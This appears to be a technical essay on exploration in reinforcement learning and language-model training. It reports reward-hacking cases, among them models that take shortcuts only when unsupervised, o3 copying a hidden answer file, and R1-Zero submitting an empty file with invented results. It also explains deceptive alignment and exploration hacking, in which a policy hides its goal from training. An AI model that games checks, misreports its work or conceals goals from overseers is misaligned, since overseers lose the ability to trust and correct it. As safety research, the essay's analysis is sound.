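Judges who see the room correct the reward model's overestimate. Feedback from judges who see the sensor reading makes the reward model predict their choices accurately, but their own mistake remains. When the first guess is low, their feedback makes the robot behave worse. Without deliberate exploration, the robot would take about 240 days on average to cover the sensor for the first time, and an exploration bonus would make the damage happen sooner.

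The guarantee for XPO applies equally to both groups, because its "true reward" is whatever reward explains the judges' choices. Random mistakes do little harm. If the judges who see the room answered at random a fifth of the time, they would still prefer cleaning in about 90% of comparisons. Mistakes that the judges share do not average out, and checking whether the judges agree would not expose them, because those who see only the sensor reading agree with one another about 90% of the time.

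Response length provides some evidence of this problem. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, the average length rose from 161 in the first round to 243 and 263 in the next two. In a larger experiment, Xiong and colleagues' final model won 30.5% of comparisons with GPT-4, but only 24.2% after a correction for length. They suspect that their judge favoured long answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, both exploration methods produced slightly longer answers than online DPO, and the exploration term may encourage this.

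Xie and colleagues hope that feedback can take models beyond human ability, because checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one. This is a good reason to trust judges where a check is decisive, but a weaker one where the harm lies outside what they check. If the robot cleaned with a solvent that ruined the floor over a year, judges who inspected the room each evening would give it full marks. They could wait a year before judging, but then each round of the loop would take a year.

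Some behaviour also has to happen before anyone can judge it. People can read dangerous instructions and reject them without anyone following them, so exploring with text can do little harm, but a robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet does the damage before the judges respond. Designers can test such behaviour safely in a simulation if the simulation reproduces the harm. Otherwise they have to rule out the behaviour in advance, using knowledge that the feedback was supposed to provide.

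## Exploration in the training of language models

A language model explores by writing several answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the ones that score best. Designers rarely set an explicit schedule for this exploration. Pretraining largely determines how varied the answers are, and the variety shrinks on its own as training continues. In some experiments, the model settles on bad behaviour because it never produces anything better. In others that look similar from the outside, the bad behaviour has the best training score or ties for it, so wider exploration would not help.

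### Learning from a group of answers

One round of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, goes as follows:

1. The model writes G answers to one prompt, drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random from its own probabilities.
2. A program or a reward model scores each answer.
3. The learner compares each score with the rest of the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
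4. It raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive A and lowers it for those with a negative A, within a limit on how much may change per round.

The group's average replaces the separate network that other methods train to estimate values, as Çağatan and Zhao (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*.

If one of four answers to a mathematics problem scores 1 for being right and the others score 0, the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between scores, so scores of 41, 47, 47 and 47 give the same advantages as scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1, which are −1.73 for the lowest answer and 0.58 for the others. If all four scores are equal, the group provides no learning signal.

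### What pretraining puts within reach

GRPO can reinforce a solution only after the model has written it at least once.

| Chance that one answer succeeds | Chance of a success in a group of 4 | In a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.16% |

If a solution takes six unusual steps in a row, each with probability 0.01, the model writes it on average once in 10¹² answers, or about once in 250 billion groups of four. In principle the model will eventually find it, as under a GLIE schedule. But unlike ε-greedy choices, a language model's random choices follow what pretraining made likely. The method also depends on this, because nearly all of the roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 are nonsense, and pretraining has already made them very unlikely.

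A base model's coverage is the total probability it gives to good answers, and it sets a lower bound on the work of any method that can only draw samples from that model and have them scored. If that probability is p, finding the first good answer takes 1/p samples on average. A better rule for learning from the samples doesn't change that figure. To lower it, designers have to change what the model writes, for instance with hints, demonstrations or partial credit for intermediate steps. The bound also applies to XPO, because its guarantee limits only the number of comparisons, not the computation needed to find a good response that the model almost never gives.

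By the same arithmetic, a model that would hack its reward once in a million attempts may finish training without doing so.

### Cooling without a schedule

In practice the range of answers narrows very quickly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training in every run where nobody intervened to preserve it. They trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms, including GRPO. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual improvement, according to a summary of the paper from June 2025. The relation between entropy H and test performance R followed the curve

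R = −a e^H + b

with constants a and b that depended on the model and the data but not on the algorithm. The quantity e^H is roughly the number of tokens between which the model is effectively choosing. When H reaches zero, only one choice is left and performance stops at b − a. Constants fitted to the first 36 updates predicted performance over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

This regularity is striking, but it doesn't show whether using up entropy caused the improvement or whether both came from learning which answers were right. At low entropy, e^H is close to 1 + H, so the curve is nearly a straight line. For any starting entropy up to 0.6, the formula turns a 73% fall in entropy into 73% to 79% of the possible gain. The fit therefore mostly records that entropy fell while performance rose.

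The mechanism behind the fall is clearer. To a first approximation, one update changes the entropy by

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δθ(a) )

where Δθ(a) is the change in the logit of action a and the covariance runs over the policy's own choices. Take a model that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. If the common answer is right, an exact gradient step of size 1 lowers the entropy by about 0.036. If the rare answer is right, the same step raises it by 0.036. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, as one would expect if the answers a pretrained model favours are usually the better ones. There is also an asymmetry in what the learner sees, since a group of four contains the rare answer only 34% of the time.

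Unlike the temperature in a cooling schedule, the effective temperature here is not set deliberately. It falls as a side effect of the model's success, and falls fastest when the model finds something easy that works. Low entropy also slows learning. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a result that, without entropy control, the policy's entropy limits the size of its gradient. Softmax policies in small problems stall in the same way. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models whose entropy collapses further are also worse at judging how likely they are to be right.

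### Keeping the answers varied

The most direct way to control exploration is the sampling temperature, which works on tokens just as Boltzmann choice works on actions. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, doubling the temperature changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. A higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely, and a long answer has more chances to contain one. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer, 61% of 500-token answers are free of such mistakes. If the chance is 1%, fewer than 1% are. Raising the temperature can therefore easily produce gibberish before it makes a rare strategy common.

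Clipping, the limit in step 4 of GRPO, also affects entropy. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by making the rewards random. Under the paper's assumptions, the upper limit on tokens with positive advantage lowers entropy, and the lower limit on tokens with negative advantage raises it. Both effects depend on a few tokens having most of the probability. Designers can therefore slow the entropy collapse by loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one.

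An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy, but Cui and colleagues found it ineffective, along with a KL penalty for leaving the reference model. They instead picked out the few tokens with the highest covariance, which cause much of the fall. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies the KL penalty to them alone. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running these methods in the training library verl, gives average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks:

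| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a looser upper clip | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. That fits the view that a lack of exploration had been the bottleneck, at least for the larger model.

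A later paper, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), compares several such methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds no ranking that holds across sizes and measures. Clip-Cov had the best average at 3 billion and KL-Cov at 7 billion. A method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the models trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems. In the 7-billion-parameter run, Clip-Cov's accuracy on that set fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as the answers grew until they hit the length limit. By then nearly every attempt was failing, so most groups of attempts had no differences in reward to learn from.

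Where the randomness falls seems to matter. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy was higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when the model was checking or correcting itself. Randomness at these points can lead to a different solution path, whereas elsewhere it may only change the wording. None of these methods is a schedule of the kind the theorems need. Most of them act on entropy indirectly, through the loss or the update rule, which makes it hard to set how entropy changes over a long run, as *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* points out.

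### Improvement from random rewards

A rising test score does not show that the reward taught the model anything. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the finding that some models get better at mathematics when their rewards have nothing to do with whether the answers are right. One suspicion was that these models, from the Qwen-Math family, had seen the test problems in pretraining. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested Llama and QwQ models, which had no reported contamination. They found that the benefit was not confined to Qwen-Math and that stronger models were more likely to gain.

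Clipping is part of the explanation. Even with random rewards, it made the outputs more confident and less varied. But Chen and colleagues found that lowering entropy alone was not enough to improve performance, which is another reason to doubt that the curve relating entropy to performance is causal. They also model the damage done when random rewards mark right answers wrong and wrong answers right. Extreme cases are more likely in small groups of answers. If each reward is a coin flip, all the answers get 0 in an average of one in 16 groups of four, but only one in 65,536 groups of sixteen.

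A coin-flip reward has the same average for every policy, so all policies tie for optimal and any search reaches the best training score. The model's behavior after such training depends entirely on its pretraining and on details of the algorithm. A less extreme tie occurs in a simple test of reward hacking.

### Gridworlds in text

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small grids in which an agent receives one reward while a second, hidden reward measures what the researchers actually want. Çağatan and Zhao turned these grids into text. The model sees the grid as rows of symbols, learns which symbol represents it and chooses among four directions. The prompt doesn't mention a goal.

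Four larger models were first tested without further training. In *Boat Race*, a boat earns points for entering arrow tiles clockwise, and the hidden reward measures its progress around the track. GPT-5-mini repeatedly moved the boat on and off a single arrow tile, and continued after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed full laps of the track.

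They then trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the grids, using GRPO with a group size of four. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps. Before training, all four models scored close to the minimum and did not show the kind of gap that appeared later.

- In *Boat Race*, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended at about 22 points of observed reward and close to 0 of hidden reward. They had learned to go back and forth.
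- In *Absent Supervisor*, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that costs the agent 30 points only when a supervisor is present, although the hidden reward always subtracts them. Two of three 7-billion-parameter runs reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25.
- In *Island Navigation*, the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The models up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode. One 14-billion-parameter run reached the goal and scored about 45.
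- In *Distributional Shift*, where the two rewards also agree, training worked at every size.

The 14-billion-parameter runs on *Boat Race* and *Absent Supervisor* stopped before they had fully converged because of their cost.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to stop the model from using the exploits. GiGPO, a method that assigns credit to single steps, made no difference on *Absent Supervisor* or *Island Navigation*. On *Absent Supervisor*, a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas delayed the exploit, but the model adopted it once it found the shortcut. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help either. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits in place, and one of 0.1 made the output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the model needed to commit to a different route for many steps, which randomness in single tokens does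 not produce.

Their explanation is failed exploration: the models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, so they never discover the safe one.

### Would a wider search have helped?

If exploration is the problem, the intended behaviour must earn more observed reward than the exploit. We can check this by adding up the rewards. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives exact returns for single episodes of *Absent Supervisor*, and we can work out the rest from the environment's rules.

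| Gridworld | Policy | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boat Race*, 50 steps | Sails laps | 25 | 50 |
| | Goes back and forth on one arrow | 25 | 0 |
| *Absent Supervisor*, average | Always takes the safe route | 41 | 41 |
| | Always takes the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| | Takes the shortcut only when unwatched | 44 | 29 |
| *Island Navigation* | Reaches the goal | about 46 | the same |
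| | Walks into the water | about −2 | the same |
| | Wanders for 50 steps | −50 | the same |

In *Boat Race*, every step subtracts 1 point and every arrow entered clockwise adds 3. A boat enters an arrow on every second step whether it sails laps or goes back and forth, so the two policies earn the same reward, as Leike and colleagues note when they describe the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao list a maximum observed reward of about 50, which is right for the original 100-step episodes but twice what is possible in 50 steps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed nearly perfect laps and earned 24. The trained models earned 22, close to the maximum of 25, so no amount of exploration could have found a policy with much higher reward. If one boat in a group of four sailed laps and the others went back and forth, all four would score 25 and GRPO would learn nothing. If the lapping boat made a mistake that lost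 it a single point, its advantage would be −1.73.

Information from outside the reward can favor one policy over another when both earn the same reward. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told to, so this tendency must have come from its earlier training.

The failure in *Absent Supervisor* comes mainly from the reward and partly from poor exploration. The safe route scores 24 points more than the shortcut when the supervisor is present and 6 points less when it is absent, so the policy with the best training score behaves well only under supervision. Better exploration would raise the hidden reward of a model that always takes the shortcut from 17 to 29, but it would also steer the model away from always taking the safe route, which earns 41. GRPO would give the 6-point difference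 as much weight as the 24-point one. In a group with one safe run and three shortcuts, the safe run would get an advantage of +1.73 with the supervisor present and −1.73 with it absent.

The trained models fit this account. A model that took the shortcut in every unwatched episode and in a third of the watched ones would average an observed reward of exactly 40 and a hidden reward of 25, which is approximately what the 14-billion-parameter model scored. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between the rewards as narrower for this model, but their rounded figures give a gap of 15 points at both 7 and 14 billion parameters, the largest that crossing the tile once per episode can produce. The larger model seems to have learned to avoid the tile more often when someone is watching.

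Of the three, only *Island Navigation* has a true local optimum. Drowning quickly scores better than wandering, and reaching the goal scores far better than either. One success in a group of four would have an advantage of 1.73, and the 14-billion-parameter run that found the goal shows that training can reinforce reaching it. Çağatan and Zhao's explanation is right here, and an exploration schedule could help.

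Leike and colleagues had in effect already run the comparison. They trained two agents, both small neural networks that started with no knowledge of the world, so initial competence could not have blocked their exploration. One of them, Rainbow, began with entirely random actions, and its exploration rate fell steadily to 0.01 over 900,000 of its million steps. Both agents solved *Island Navigation*, but stepped into the water more than a hundred times while learning to do so. Both also learned to go back and forth in *Boat Race* and to take the shortcut in *Absent Supervisor* when the supervisor was absent. The schedule overcame the local optimum in *Island Navigation* but did not fix the problems in the other two environments.

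The Qwen2.5 models' initial competence is also doubtful. Before training, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models averaged an observed reward of −50 in *Absent Supervisor*, the score for taking 50 steps without reaching the goal. They may have recognised the goal in some sense, but they were not good at reaching it.

Rainbow's exploration schedule caused a problem in another grid, where an adversary puts a reward in whichever of two boxes the agent seems less likely to choose. The best strategy is to choose at random. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall and wait until exploratory moves carried it to one of the boxes. This worked reasonably well until the exploration rate fell, after which the policy performed poorly.

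### What changed the outcome

Gallego gave models the missing information directly, without changing the network. The model plays three episodes, receives a warning after each dangerous step that something was dangerous, with no further detail, and writes itself a set of rules for the next round. After three rounds of *Absent Supervisor*, Gemini 3 Flash took the safe route in all three runs and earned 41 on both rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned a median hidden reward of 25, with a range from 17 to 41, compared with 17 in every run without warnings.

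Gemini also reached a median score of 41, 3 points below the training optimum, without any warnings when it reflected on the observed reward alone, though at least one run ended as low as 17. The good result depended on the model generalising from the punishments it had seen, and on its search being too short to reveal that they stopped when the supervisor left.

Gallego reports that reflection on reward alone made Claude worse in *Boat Race*, and calls this reward hacking. It appears to have been a failure of search instead, because Claude's observed reward fell along with its hidden reward. In episodes of 20 steps, its median observed reward was −5, against 10 for the laps it sailed by default, and its hidden reward fell from 20 to −10.

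The warnings in these experiments come from the hidden reward, so the method works only if somebody can recognise danger in the first place. False alarms can also hurt its performance when the danger is subtle. When at least a fifth of the harmless steps in *Absent Supervisor* triggered a warning, Claude's hidden reward fell from 41 to 17.

### How models come upon exploits

In the gridworlds, the exploit was nearly the first thing that worked. In larger tasks, it can be so hard to find that training never reaches it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce hacking deliberately, using about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of flaw in the programs that checked the solutions. Some flaws were trivial, such as accepting any code that contained a particular comment. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, under many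 different settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the supposed hacks were real attempts at a solution that were faulty but passed a weak checker.

Hacking became common only when the prompt asked for it, which suggests that the models were able to hack but tended not to try. EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

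Low coverage of the exploits protects a model like Qwen from learning them, much as the cleaning robot at C keeps cleaning properly because it rarely tampers with the sensor. More varied sampling would presumably have led the model to the exploits sooner, although EleutherAI did not test this. Changing the prompt was enough to remove the protection.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 already trained models for exploits on multi-step tasks that involve tools. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and pretraining. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, used exploits 0.6% of the time. This is good evidence that training after pretraining affects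 exploit rates, but Thaman points out that the two models differ in all of their later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. V3's rate also rests on very few cases, since each model was tested on 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks.

The episodes show that models can find exploits with little searching. In one task, the honest solution was to filter a large log file, which took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two calls to list the task folder, find a file containing the answers and copy them. In another task, R1-Zero read the script for checking its work, saw that the script never opened the required trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented results. In 72% of the episodes with exploits, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the exploit, often as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

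Closing off the shortcuts, for example by removing access to the grader's files, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without reducing the number of tasks the models solved. But models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. Thaman interprets this to mean that their training suppresses exploits only while they can still find an honest solution.

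## Policies that earn the same reward for different reasons

A search can find the maximum of a correct reward and still produce the wrong policy, because several policies may share the best training score. Designers can change the reward to separate policies that act differently in training, but no exploration schedule or reward based on behaviour can separate policies that act alike in every situation training can produce. The designers then have to change the situations or influence which policy the learner finds first.

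### Identical behaviour gives identical signals

Let T be the set of all situations that can arise in training, whatever actions the learner tries. Suppose two policies, π and π′, give every action the same probability in every situation in T. Under π, the probability of an episode is

μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

where μ(s₀) is the probability of starting in s₀. Replacing π with π′ leaves every factor unchanged, so the two policies produce the same episodes equally often. They therefore earn the same average return and the same entropy and novelty bonuses, and people who watch them have no grounds for preferring one to the other.

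Exploration doesn't separate π from π′. Mixing in random actions or raising the temperature gives the same result for both. A schedule can separate policies that agree only on their usual route, because random actions lead away from it, but π and π′ agree throughout T, which includes every situation that any choice of actions could reach.

The gradient needs more care. Each logit gets the same signal under both policies, because that signal depends only on how they act and the rewards that follow. The update to a network's weights, however, is the sum over all situations and actions of

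(signal for the logit) × (effect of the weights on that logit)

and the second factor depends on how the network computes its outputs. Two networks that act alike in T can therefore respond differently to the same signals. The architecture, the starting weights or a penalty on large weights may favour C, the robot that cleans properly, over C′, the one that will throw away people's bags. They may just as well favour C′, because nothing in the update carries information about which of the two the designers wanted.

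### Exploring actions and varying situations

An exploration schedule changes what the learner does in the offices, mazes or game levels that the designers supply, but not which ones they supply. If nobody brings a bag to the training office, a cleaning robot can try every action there and never find a bag beside a desk.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which also ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agent was rewarded for exactly what the designers wanted. But when the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and generally ran past the coin to the end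 of the level.

In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava, since the agent did not seek out the coin and continued rightward after passing it.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and larger shares helped more. The effect is surprisingly strong, since ignoring the coin lowers the training score only slightly. If an agent that ignores the coin still touches it in about 55% of the changed levels, it loses about 45% of the reward in 2% of levels, or less than 1% overall.

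The variety in training needn't cover every case the agent will meet. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. An agent in a maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

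In another maze, the agent could not rely on position and learned to reach a yellow diagonal line wherever it was. It then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the choice came from the network's own tendencies. Whether the choice was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

Two networks can learn different goals from the same rewards in the same run. PPO, the algorithm used in these experiments, trains the policy alongside a critic, a second network that estimates values. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimates peaked just before the wall, but the policy moved through it all 114 times it got that far.

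### Searching for the levels that matter

Designers often don't know which detail to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose to find it automatically, by training the policy on the levels where it falls furthest short. They measure the shortfall of policy π on level θ by its regret:

regret(π, θ) = best possible return on θ − return of π on θ

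Both returns are averages under the true goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner", has regret above C on that level. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and on the others every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In deployment, the share of distinguishing levels rises to β.

Standard training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels and stops within ε of the best average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is at most ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best average return there. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing on most training levels and at most 1 on the remaining fraction α, so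 its average loss is at most α. With α and ε both at 0.01, β at 0.9 and C at 0.8, a policy within 0.01 of the best training score can lose more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

Their alternative is *minimax regret*, which minimizes the policy's largest regret on any level. The policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy has no regret anywhere. Any policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on average in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This rules out policies that pursue a bad proxy goal, because they have high regret on levels where the proxy conflicts with the intended goal.

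In practice, a second algorithm, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret, and the policy trains on those. One version, PLR⊥, can replay only levels drawn from the original mix. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it has stored.

The researchers tested both on three maze games. In one, cheese usually lay in the top left corner. With a fixed mix of levels, the mouse still headed for the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. With all the regret-based methods, it learned to seek the cheese when that share was 1%, and with some it did so at lower shares. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three games at every positive share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

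If the original mix contains no distinguishing levels, PLR⊥ has none to replay. ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralisation if its edits created some.

The adversary also needs the best possible return on each level, which designers can seldom calculate. A common substitute is the highest return the learner has ever achieved on that level. This substitute failed in a game in which a mouse uses keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, which made a high return unlikely to occur by chance. The estimated regret was unreliable on levels of the test kind, and ACCEL did worse than training on the fixed mix. Exploring situations therefore depends on exploring actions, because if the learner never finds the good solution to a level, the estimated regret can be low even when the learner still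 has much to learn there.

The guarantee also assumes a reliable reward in every level, including the rare ones. If covering the dirt sensor still earned 10, a robot that cleaned properly would have a regret of 3, and the method would train it to cover the sensor in every office.

The number of possible proxy goals also makes them hard to rule out. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* considers adversarial training against every wrong goal that is easier to reach than the intended one. If ease is measured by description length in bits, a 20-bit goal has about a million shorter alternatives and a 50-bit goal has about 10¹⁵. A single training level can rule out many of them, but the difficulty still grows exponentially with the complexity of the intended goal.

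### Deceptive alignment

A policy that ignores a misplaced coin reveals its goal as soon as somebody moves the coin. A deceptively aligned policy would conceal its goal for as long as it expected exposure to have consequences. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives three conditions for this:

1. The policy has a goal that extends across updates to its weights.
2. It can model the fact that training selects for a particular objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
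3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training ends or because of something it does.

Without the first condition, the policy's goals do not depend on what later versions of it do. Without the second, it has no reason to give up anything in the current episode, and without the third, it gains nothing by waiting.

The paper's example is a small grid in which training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training corrects it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and to B in the other three, it reaches B three times, so its wrong goal leads it to behave well in training.

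Good training behaviour is therefore no evidence for an intended policy over a deceptive one. Suppose that, before training, the designers think there is a 60% chance of getting the intended policy, a 39% chance of getting one that would misbehave openly, and a 1% chance of getting a deceptive one. If they then see flawless behaviour, they can rule out the openly misbehaving policy, which raises the chance of the intended policy to 98.4% and the chance of a deceptive one to 1.6%. The odds between those two are still 60 to 1, and more flawless behaviour in training won't change them.

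More training does not necessarily correct the goal either. Once the policy always does what training rewards, its goal has almost no effect on its actions, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change. The paper calls this crystallisation.

Minimax regret would exclude such a policy only if training could reproduce whatever the policy uses to recognise deployment. The paper lists cues that training may be unable to reproduce, such as a memory longer than any the system had in training, a real opportunity to act against its programmers, or the factors of a number too large for anyone to have factorised yet.

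It is unclear how likely deceptive alignment is. The paper treats this as a separate question from whether deceptive alignment is possible, and describes its analysis as speculative. Its main argument for taking the risk seriously is that many more wrong goals than right ones fit the training data, so a goal that becomes fixed early is probably wrong. A capable policy might also infer the training objective from its environment before small weight updates have corrected its goal.

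However, it is not obvious why training would produce goals that span weight updates unless the tasks require planning across episodes. A policy is also unlikely to learn by trial and error that the threat of modification can end, so it would have to infer this or start out expecting it. Looking for chances to defect also takes computation that an honest policy can spend on the task. The CoinRun results don't settle this question, because goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a policy that plans, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not address policies that do.

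Deception takes extra computation, which matters for exploration schedules because it could break the tie in reward between the deceptive policy and the honest one. The paper warns that deception might still be a local optimum with no clear way out, though annealing the weights could in principle provide one. Suppose the extra computation lowers the deceptive policy's training score by 0.01. If equally many settings of the weights produced each policy, the long-run odds in favour of the honest one would be about 1.1 to 1 at temperature 0.1 and 22,000 to 1 at temperature 0.001. But nobody knows how high the barrier between the two policies is, or whether the extra computation would lower the score enough to matter on a hard task.

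All of this assumes that the policy does not control the search. A model that can influence its own sampling could withhold exploration to change the outcome of training, which is how the LessWrong topic page *Exploration Hacking* defines the term. Convergence proofs therefore need randomness that the policy does not control.

### What the learner finds first

When several policies tie, the order in which the learner encounters them can decide which one it learns. Suppose three behaviours earn 1, 1 and 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The natural gradient multiplies the first two probabilities by the same factor at every update, so they end at 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their original odds of 3 to 1. The plain softmax gradient raises the logit of the more common behaviour faster, so the gap between them widens. An entropy bonus would even out the two probabilities,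 but only because the behaviours are different actions, so it has no such effect on C and C′, which act alike.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it during training, and that a trained agent does not necessarily want reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The computations active at those moments concern trash, so training strengthens them. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will not have been rewarded for seeking the button, and pressing it might replace the robot's concern for trash with something else. Turner therefore expects the robot to leave the button alone.

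He argues that selection for high reward doesn't refute this, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward.

Turner recognises that convergence theorems conflict with his argument. An algorithm that backs up values through every state, as tabular methods do, would train an agent to cross the world for a drug if the drug carried enough reward. He replies that an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so capable agents won't explore that way and the theorems don't apply to them.

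The argument therefore weakens as the limits on exploration are relaxed. Slow enough annealing, for example, would take the cleaning robot from C to E, however rarely it had touched its sensor before. Planning can have a similar effect without physical trials, since a program that searches for the highest-scoring sequence of moves, as AlphaZero does in board games, doesn't need a history of reward for each one. Turner limits his essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on LessWrong, cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. However, even with unlimited search, training history can still determine which of several policies with the same score is learned.

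Part of the original case is also weaker for language models, because they learn what reward is in pretraining, before reinforcement learning starts. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner accepts this and considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. He still thinks that in most observed hacking, models are finding unintended solutions to a task rather than pursuing reward directly. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards modifying its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

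### Exploring motivations

A proposal from March 2026 tries to make use of the same observation. It argues that reinforcement learning explores motivations as well as actions. The term "motivations" refers to high-level features inside the network that help determine what it writes and stay partly the same across environments, and it implies nothing about feelings. In a simulated negotiation, honest cooperation, flattery and veiled threats may all secure the same deal, and so the same reward, but each could lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

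In GRPO, the mix of answers a model samples could affect which kind of reasoning is reinforced more. Suppose that, in a group of four answers, two solve a problem with honest reasoning, one solves it while reasoning about how to satisfy the checker, and one fails. Each of the three successes gets an advantage of 0.58, so honest reasoning gets twice as much total reinforcement as reasoning about the checker. If the model had sampled the two kinds of reasoning in the opposite proportions, reasoning about the checker would have gained more. The two kinds of answer differ in behaviour because their reasoning is visible, but a reward based only on the result is the same for both.

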